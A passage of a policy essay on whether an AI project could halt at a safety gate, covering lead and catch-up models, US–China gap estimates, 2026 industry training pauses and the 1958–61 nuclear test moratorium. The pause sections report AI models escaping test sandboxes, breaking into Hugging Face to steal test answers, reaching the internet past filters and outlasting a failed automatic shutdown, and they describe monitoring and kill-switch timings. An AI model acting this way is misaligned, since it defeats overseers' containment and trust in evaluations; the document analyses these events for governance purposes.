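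The reply is weaker for the strict gate that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, since almost every model would fail it for lack of proof that it is safe. Suppose that the gate stops every flawed model but also 95 percent of sound ones. A failure then raises the risk only from 0.25 to about 0.26, below the 0.3 at which halting becomes worthwhile. A racing government would find the strictest gate the easiest to dismiss, because its officials could truthfully call the failure a formality. A project could reduce this problem by recording whether a model failed because a test found danger or because the proof was missing. It would have much less excuse for overriding a failure if a test had found danger.

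## How long a lead lets a program stand still

In the worked example, a project that had failed its gate was better off halting as long as its chance of arriving first stayed above about one half. A project with a long enough lead could stop for months and keep its chance above that level. Some of the people who most want America to beat China accept this reasoning and conclude that the country should build up its lead now so that it can slow down later.

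### The case for securing a lead

The best-known version of the argument is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI that does AI research to take the leading program from roughly human-level systems to far stronger ones within months. During that period, the developers may need to delay by about six months or move much of their computing power to alignment research. He thinks a treaty could not give them the time, because each side would gain too much by secretly breaking it, so the time would have to come out of the lead. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead and stay well in front, but a country two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly keep racing.

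The same essay holds that a lead of mere months could be militarily decisive at that stage. A six-month halt would still leave 18 months of a 24-month lead, but it would be harder to order than the remaining lead suggests, because the president would be giving up those six months when each was worth most, after hearing for years that every month counted.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) suggests that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in chip export controls and stopped Chinese companies from "distilling" American models (training a model on the outputs of a better one). That lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. In a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to require them.

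The paper does not propose using the lead to halt, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued against halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but that pacing does not mean halting. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

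Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and make its models harder to copy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. The figure of 12 to 24 months could still be right, but it is a judgment about what new policies could achieve, and the same paper put the actual lead in May at "at least several months".

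Even the longer figure might not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. Lifland would still pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, the lead gives the United States time to negotiate. It could also allow time for a specific repair to a model that had failed its gate, but not for solving alignment from scratch.

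### From months of lead to months of halt

A program with a six-month lead can usually stand still for more than six months before a follower catches up. Its lead is the number of months since it was where the follower is now. The catch-up time, which is the number of months the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped, is usually longer because followers copy the leader, and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy.

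Gan turns this into a formula. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. Diffusion, meaning progress that comes from the leader's published, copied or stolen work, closes a fixed fraction of whatever gap remains, δ. With a gap of G, the follower therefore moves at a speed of a + δG. While the leader keeps moving, the gap stays open and diffusion stays fast. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion shrinks with it, until the follower has only its own research to rely on. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives

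T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a),

where T* is the catch-up time in months, G is the gap on the day of the halt and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio δG/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research on that day. The larger it is, the more the follower slows down as it approaches.

Suppose the lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. Call the gap 100 points. A follower that has been keeping pace covers 100 points in six months, or 16.7 a month. For the catch-up to take twelve months instead of six, δ has to be about 0.133 and a about 3.4 points a month. The formula then gives this path:

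| Months since the halt | Gap left (points) | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. A government watching only the early months of its halt might panic at how fast its lead was shrinking, although the loss slows after that.

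Gan takes both the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, then works backward to the share of the follower's progress that must come from diffusion, about 80 percent. If the lead were four months, a twelve-month catch-up would require a share of 94 percent, and if it were eight months, 58 percent. Nobody has measured this share, and the catch-up time depends heavily on it. By the same formula, a follower that got half its progress from diffusion would close a six-month lead in about 8.3 months, and one that got none would close it in six.

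This matters for the secured-lead argument because security and export controls work partly by cutting diffusion. They lengthen the lead, but they also make the follower less dependent on the leader, so it slows down less when the leader stops. An 18-month lead over a rival that copies nothing allows a halt of about 18 months, not 36.

A leader can also fall behind for a while and still finish first. In Gan's fuller model, where research speeds up as computing power grows and models improve, the follower draws level after the leader halts for 12 months, but the leader restarts with far more computing power and pulls away again. Even if the leader halts for 36 months while the follower advances, the leader finishes first, in month 39.6. A president might still find such a long halt hard to accept, because the rival would have the world's best AI for many months and could use it, for example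 in cyberattacks, before the leader recovered.

The leader could also slow its research sharply instead of stopping. It keeps its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's numbers takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power.

### What a one-sided pause does to the risk

Gan's simulations cover an 18-month progression from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In them, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and puts the freed computing power into safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a full race to 29 percent. The leader's system accounts for 67 percentage points of the full-race risk and the follower's for 13. With the pause, these fall to 19 and 10.

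Almost all of the benefit comes from the safety research. If the project spends the same 12 months serving customers and does no safety research, the risk falls only to 71 percent.

The inputs are scenario judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project gave the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed as an example, and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan added other assumptions, such as the follower learning about safety at half the leader's rate. If the climb takes 36 months instead of 18, the best one-sided pause leaves a risk of 49 percent, compared with 87 percent in a race. The results depend more on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other than on any of these. Without it, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower still finishes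 its own poorly understood system. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety advances, that 94 percent would fall to 47, so a government that halts would have good reason to give its safety research away.

A government could try to buy a longer halt by slowing the follower. Gan compares three ways:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Global risk if the leader uses the longest pause that keeps its lead |
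|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 | 24% |
| Its own research 25 percent slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 18% |

The first two changes stand for limits on chips, and the third for better protection of algorithms. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In Gan's model, halving diffusion gives more than twice as much extra time as halving the growth of research capacity. This doesn't settle which policy is better, because the model omits their costs and feasibility, and the two halvings would take different amounts of effort. Limits on chips can also slow diffusion, since Anthropic notes that a company needs a certain amount of computing power to distill a model effectively. Still,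 limits on the growth of computing power take time to have an effect, so a halt that begins next month would benefit sooner from better protection of algorithms.

Each of the three changes adds less than three months. To halt for two years, a government would need a much larger initial lead or a rival that also stopped.

Some slowdown rules lower the leader's own risk but can leave the world at much higher risk than racing would. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 65, but if a rival keeps racing, it raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97. A rule that researchers may use only older models lowers the leader's risk to 68 percent and raises the global risk to 87. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the climb in capability. Slowing to a crawl fails in a different way, because most of the remaining risk comes from the follower. If the leader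 puts 0.85 percent of its computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety, it barely keeps its lead for almost four years. Its own system then accounts for only 4 percentage points of risk, while the follower's accounts for 64.

These results are a problem for safety gates because a gate, like a risk ceiling, stops the project when danger appears, which will probably be late. Gan's 12-month pause works best at the start of the climb, but the project cannot choose to fail its test then. A state project could respond by setting strict gates early, before its models do most of the research, and planning its longest halt for that point.

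The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion about timing and most wants to slow down late, when haste is riskiest and smarter AI systems could make better use of the time for safety research. Gan's calculations leave out the second advantage because Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge no matter how capable the model doing it is. If much stronger models are much better at safety research, and the state project can trust them even after a failed gate, a late halt would look better than Gan's figures suggest.

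### How far ahead the United States is

The best recent estimates of the American lead range from about three to eight months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, and also cites estimates of roughly seven months. The Council added that the real gap might be widening, because American companies were using AI to speed up work on their next models. In August the AI Futures Project estimated a gap of four to eight months.

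Other signs pointed to a smaller gap. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a public comparison of text models. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, which now seemed to have shrunk much faster than expected. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in performance at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. China Daily is state-owned and has an interest in reporting a small gap, but its figure is consistent with the narrowing that the other sources reported.

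Gan's formula needs the lead in months, so a gap in percent has to be converted first. A 3 percent gap on a test is a three-month lead if the best score rises by one percent a month, but it could be a year if progress on that test has nearly stopped. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. A classified state project would make this problem worse for both sides.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Chinese companies also use American chips. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.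 Export law does not prevent this because it covers chip sales, not remote access. Anthropic cites another estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Even that ratio of one eleventh, or about 9 percent, is less favorable to the leader than the one in Gan's main scenario, where the follower's own research runs only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a follower with 9 percent would do its own research at about 30 percent of the leader's pace, against 13 percent in the main scenario. Gan also runs a similar case, with the follower at 27 percent of the leader's pace and the same six-month lead, in which the follower catches up in 9.1 months. The comparison assumes that Chinese researchers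 use their chips as well as American ones do, which may overstate or understate their ability, but it suggests that expecting a year of safety from a six-month lead is somewhat optimistic.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that, for planning a halt, the current gap matters less than how it would change if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part obtained from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. During a halt, distillation would yield less and less as the Chinese models approached the frozen American ones, but smuggled chips would keep working at full speed, so they belong with the follower's own research in Gan's formula.

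tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and looks fixable. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. A state project that sold no access to its models would close this channel for its own work. But if private companies went on selling models nearly as good, much of the diffusion would continue.

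### Stolen leads, misjudged leads and frightened rivals

Diffusion is gradual in Gan's formula, but a theft can happen overnight. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have everything needed to run it, and the catch-up time would fall to zero. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. It therefore thinks that racing could hand China superhuman systems right after American companies built them, and that slowing down to improve security might produce a larger lead later. This is one of the better arguments for halting early. But a state project would have to secure its models before a safety gate halted it, because its newest model would not change during the halt and a rival would have all that time to steal it. The rival might not know that the model had just failed a safety test.

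Stealing methods does less damage, but it is easier. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that a thief could pass on the key recipes in an hour-long phone call, and that Chinese engineers already had the practical skill to use them. If stolen methods doubled the speed of the follower's own research from the day of the halt, the catch-up time in the example would fall from twelve months to about eight. It would also fall to about eight months if stolen work instead closed half of the gap at once, because diffusion would soon have closed much of that half anyway.

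Governments also misjudge leads, and a halt magnifies the error. When diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, each month of error in the estimated lead becomes about two months of error in the catch-up time. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek's model implies a catch-up time of about 16 months, while DeepSeek's own range implies six to 12. A government that relied on CAISI's estimate and ordered a one-year halt could be overtaken halfway through. It would be safer to base the length of the first stage on the lowest serious estimate and extend the halt only if the rival turned out to be slower. A government could also wrongly believe its lead had vanished, as American officials did about missiles in the late 1950s, and refuse a halt that its lead would easily allow.

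Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the idea of a lead. A country may be ahead on one kind of capability and behind on another, and military strength also depends on manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances. A few months' disadvantage in models therefore need not decide a war, and officials who believed that would have less to fear from a halt and could justify one more easily. But many supporters of a state AGI project would back it because they believe such a disadvantage could decide a war.

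Bauschard also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Aschenbrenner had already warned that states would have a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before it pulled irreversibly ahead. A lead long enough to allow a halt could therefore provoke an attack before the project reached its gate. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, and expects China to accept because it would have no other option. Anthropic likewise thinks talks on safety would go best from a position of strength. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, disagrees in part. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a mutual deal.

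Chip controls and tighter security would let a halt last longer, but to Beijing they would look like preparations to stay ahead for good. Lifland's early pause would be less threatening, since the United States would stop before it had an overwhelming advantage. But it would have to rely on the lead the country has now, which on current estimates would allow a pause of roughly six months to a little over a year.

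## What happened when AI companies paused training in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models for safety reasons in the summer and fall of 2026, while competitors continued. No state has halted an AGI project, so these two pauses are the closest real-world tests of a safety gate.

### The summer pause

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. One model was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was an unreleased prototype, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's tests.

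OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece and let some resume under new controls. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company gave these details on August 18, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the breach forced a pause in training, Axios reported.

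The summer pause was partly a response to the accidental breach and partly the result of a safety gate starting to take effect. On August 7, OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that played no part in the breach, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first at that level.

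Much of the company kept working. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI used them to check its safeguards before starting its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. That run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Many other jobs also waited until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

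### The September pause

On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted a public chatbot. It was supposed to be working from a stored copy of the web. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

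OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The company said its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). This pause was closer than the summer one to the gate that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, because OpenAI stopped when its safety case turned out to rest on a false assumption.

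OpenAI resumed training on October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, counted from the escape. But OpenAI first stopped the affected run and decided on the wider pause later. It announced the wider pause on September 25, so the full stop lasted between six and 11 days. ChatGPT and the company's other public services stayed available throughout, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

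OpenAI decided to resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had attacked the system again. It abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment measures, although the old run had already penalized this kind of escape. Training restarted in offline environments.

These conditions fell well short of a full safety case. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and when it resumed training three days later, it had mainly shown that it had repaired one flaw. In August it had described new controls to isolate its riskier work from the internet, but about a month later a model got out anyway. The company told Condon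 (2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*) that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

### Stopping a run in 35 seconds

In November OpenAI described a system meant to prevent another failed shutdown. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects to every job in the company's research infrastructure that runs a model, and it halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The models also stop if the system goes down, so a model that disabled it would stop itself. That makes the design sensible for a state project.

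The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, the company aims for its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the job, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection. Some of the monitoring also relies on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which does not always reflect its real goals (Fortune, 2026).

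Being able to stop a training run quickly also does not keep it stopped once managers want to restart it. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The August announcement did not identify who ordered the summer pause. The board committee can halt releases, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Those requests concerned releases, not training. Nothing in OpenAI's published account of either pause resembles the supermajority vote that Hastings-Woodhouse would require for a restart.

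### Why Anthropic did not pause

On August 14, four days before OpenAI gave its account of the summer pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its own safety measures. Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that the companies had swapped roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public.

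Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but it had incidents too. After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests, it disclosed three in which models had reached real outside systems because a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing some of its training environments and pausing non-essential training. If that report is accurate, Anthropic carried out a limited version of the pause it had said was unnecessary.

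A state that halted at a gate could expect a similar answer from its rival. The rival could continue without being reckless, because it could sincerely believe that its own safeguards worked and that the failure was the other side's problem. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the government share evidence of a dangerous capability with China, but this might not persuade Beijing that its own system had the same flaw.

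### What company policies allow when a rival moves ahead

OpenAI's safety policy has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements", as quoted by AINews. The company added this clause in April 2025 and said it would make rigorous checks before using it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the policy the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August the company said it would revise the policy.

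Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. That commitment had included the exception for less cautious competitors that Hastings-Woodhouse described. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company explained its decision by pointing to what would happen if a single developer paused to put safety measures in place. Four months later, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

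Those changes are a reason to doubt safety gates in general. Anthropic made its promise when the danger was distant and withdrew it as the danger approached, which is what one would expect if governments also find gates easier to write than to obey. OpenAI's conduct is evidence against this, because it paused even though it could have used its policy as an excuse to relax. But it lost only a few weeks, and a company can easily ignore an escape clause when stopping sets it back so little.

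OpenAI's clause would not work unchanged for a state project, because it depends on a rival publicly releasing a system, and a rival state might never release its best model. An equivalent rule would have to depend on intelligence about the rival's secret work, and officials who wanted to continue could find some report that the rival had cut corners.

### The petition and the antitrust suit

The July petition by AI workers, "Pacing the Frontier", stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", but it did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support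 it.

In September, Amodei called publicly for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman backed the call. Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

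American antitrust law generally lets a company cut its own output, but not agree with its competitors that they will all cut theirs. A company is therefore free to pause training alone, when it has the most to lose, but takes a legal risk if it coordinates the pause with rivals. Governments are in a better position because two states can negotiate a joint halt without breaking any such law.

OpenAI has since argued for shared rules. In October, it called in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* for collective action by the leading companies and for government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. By December it was proposing that every developer show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would test how well people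 can monitor a model, but the company has not said where the threshold would lie or how to pass it. OpenAI argued partly that its own pause had hurt its competitive position, and it wanted an arrangement in which it would not have to stop alone again.

### A stop ordered by the government

Earlier in the summer, the US government had forced two companies to suspend or delay access to their models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. Officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay its full rollout and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan said the government had intervened with few rules and little transparency.

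The US government can clearly stop a leading company from offering a model, even at considerable commercial cost. But the suspension cut off access to finished models and did not stop the training of new ones. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, so they help protect a lead, whereas a halt would reduce it. The government was also restricting a private company's product. If it ran the project itself, the agency with the power to order a halt might answer to the same president who wanted the project to win.

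### How far the comparison reaches

When one company pauses, its country loses very little ground to rivals. Anthropic and other American developers kept working when OpenAI stopped in September, so the American lead over China may not have shrunk. If a state project had absorbed the leading companies or monopolized their computing power, no other domestic developer could maintain the lead during a pause. In the worked example with a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, a complete two-week stop would let the follower close between 7 and 8 percent of the gap. A government could probably tolerate that, but no company has tried anything close to the 12-month halt in Gan's simulations.

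OpenAI also had specific problems to fix during both of its pauses. Its engineers knew which network controls had failed and could test whether the new ones worked. If a state project found that its model was hiding abilities and nobody knew how to fix this, the managers would have no obvious date for restarting. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

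Publicity probably also helped. Hugging Face had reported the July break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. Freedman thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused, and several senior safety staff had already gone. In a classified project, a model might escape into another part of a government network without outsiders finding out, and staff who resigned in protest could not legally explain why. Officials could then keep training after an incident that would have forced a company to stop.

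On the other hand, a state project would have no shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when they made these decisions, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to hide its problems or push ahead. It paused anyway, so commercial pressure alone does not make a short halt impossible. But a company that stops mostly risks revenue, and it can hope to win back customers. A president who believed that China might gain a decisive military advantage would fear an irreversible loss. During the September pause, President Trump was already saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

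OpenAI also did not need Anthropic to believe it had paused, because the safety benefits inside the company were the same either way. Outsiders knew about the pauses mainly from OpenAI's own statements. A state that hoped its halt would persuade China to slow down would need to provide much better evidence than its own statements.

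## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and its collapse

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. They had signed no treaty, and no inspector visited a test site. The halt ended when the Soviet Union, after months of secret preparation, began its most extensive test series yet.

### The offer of August 1958

The main pressure to stop testing came from public fear of radioactive fallout. An American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its testing, which put pressure on Washington to respond.

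That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They studied how to detect explosions from radioactive debris, sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Their report left unclear who would staff the posts and how the monitoring organization would decide when to inspect a suspicious site.

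The day after the Geneva experts finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower, 1958). After that he would renew the suspension a year at a time, provided that an inspection system was working and the two sides were making progress on larger arms control measures. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a scientist who had helped run the American tests, reports that Khrushchev agreed to begin talks on October 31 but did not agree to a moratorium.

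All three countries then hurried to test before the talks began. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. An AI project that knew the date of a halt in advance could similarly rush through its largest training runs. A safety gate that stops work as soon as a model fails gives the project less opportunity to do this.

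On October 30 the Soviet Union claimed the right to keep testing until it had matched the number of American and British tests since March, and on November 1 and 3, after the talks had opened, it set off two small explosions. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based partly on interviews with the negotiators, interpret these partly as a warning that Moscow would not accept a cutoff date chosen by the West. On November 7, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958), the president said that the explosions had freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being". Three weeks later the Soviet delegation again claimed the right to test, but its government held no more tests.

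Eisenhower could have used the two Soviet bombs as an excuse to end the moratorium in its first week. They were small and apparently unsophisticated, so he lost little by overlooking them.

### A halt renewed week by week

Eisenhower's promise covered one year, and he later extended it to the end of 1959. That December, Vice President Richard Nixon met senior officials to discuss what should follow. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, proposed telling the public that the United States had no present intention of testing, while privately treating the halt as week-to-week, according to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Nixon worried that such a halt could in effect become indefinite. He also thought world opinion would prevent Eisenhower from ordering any test within the next sixty days unless the Soviets did something egregious.

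Nobody at the meeting showed that the country urgently needed to test new weapons. The president's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, said a panel had found that the weapons then in development did not require immediate tests. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, reported "no evidence whatsoever" of Soviet underground testing.

In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959), the president announced on December 29 that the American commitment would lapse in two days. The United States would then be free to resume testing, but would announce its intention first. It held off for another 20 months, though it had promised only to give notice. Resuming would have been embarrassing, and waiting another week never seemed to do much harm. A state AGI project would find it harder to keep extending a pause if its rival kept training.

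### What the instruments could detect

Countries could detect open-air tests from a distance by the radioactive debris they spread. An underground explosion might release none, and monitors using seismographs could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send a team to the source of any suspicious tremor, as one American negotiator recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy.

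The Geneva experts had based their estimate of how well the proposed network would detect underground tests largely on a single explosion. In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States fired several more, and the results convinced American officials that the network would work less well than the experts had thought. The Soviets resisted discussing the new data until late 1959. Burr and Montford point out that the American conclusion later turned out to be wrong. The moratorium made such mistakes harder to correct, because scientists could not set off more nuclear explosions to check their methods until the two sides agreed on rules for research shots.

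American scientists also raised the possibility of "decoupling", or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes it and sends out strong tremors, but in a big enough cavity the hot gas has room to expand and pushes less violently on the walls, so the tremors are weaker. A 10-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton one, according to *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a 1996 paper from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The United States later tried the method in Mississippi, where it made a cavity with a 5.3-kiloton explosion in 1964 and set off a much smaller device inside it in 1966.

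Decoupling was possible, but it was less clear that anyone would try it. Kistiakowsky told Nixon's meeting that a suitable hole would cost $20 million to $50 million. He compared the idea to testing a bomb behind the moon, which was also possible. Herter thought that not knowing exactly what American instruments could detect might deter the Soviets from cheating.

Some Americans were sure that the Soviets were cheating. Edward Teller maintained publicly that they had been testing underground since the moratorium began. In the summer of 1961, Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to examine the claim. The panel concluded that the Soviets could have tested in secret, but there was no evidence either way. Carson Mark, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, did not believe they had. He added that tests small enough to hide could not have changed the strategic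 balance much, according to Ogle.

The official Russian list of nuclear tests, published in 1996, has none for 1959 or 1960. The list is self-reported and leaves out most experiments with a yield of about a ton of TNT or less, but it agrees with what American intelligence found at the time. The Soviet halt appears to have been real, although the United States could not confirm it. The suspicion that the Soviets were testing secretly gave Americans who wanted to resume testing an argument that nobody could disprove.

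### The quarrel over inspections

By the spring of 1960, the two sides had agreed on the outline of a treaty. It would ban every test except small underground ones, which they would suspend under a separate moratorium. They still had to decide how long that moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would accept.

The United States wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to sample about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, a number it openly called political. In May 1961 the West offered to go down to 12, with one inspection for every five tremors that qualified, but Moscow refused. In November it withdrew its offer of three and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments. By February 1963 the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered two or three, according to a chronology in Time, but they still could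 not agree. American negotiators doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with only three.

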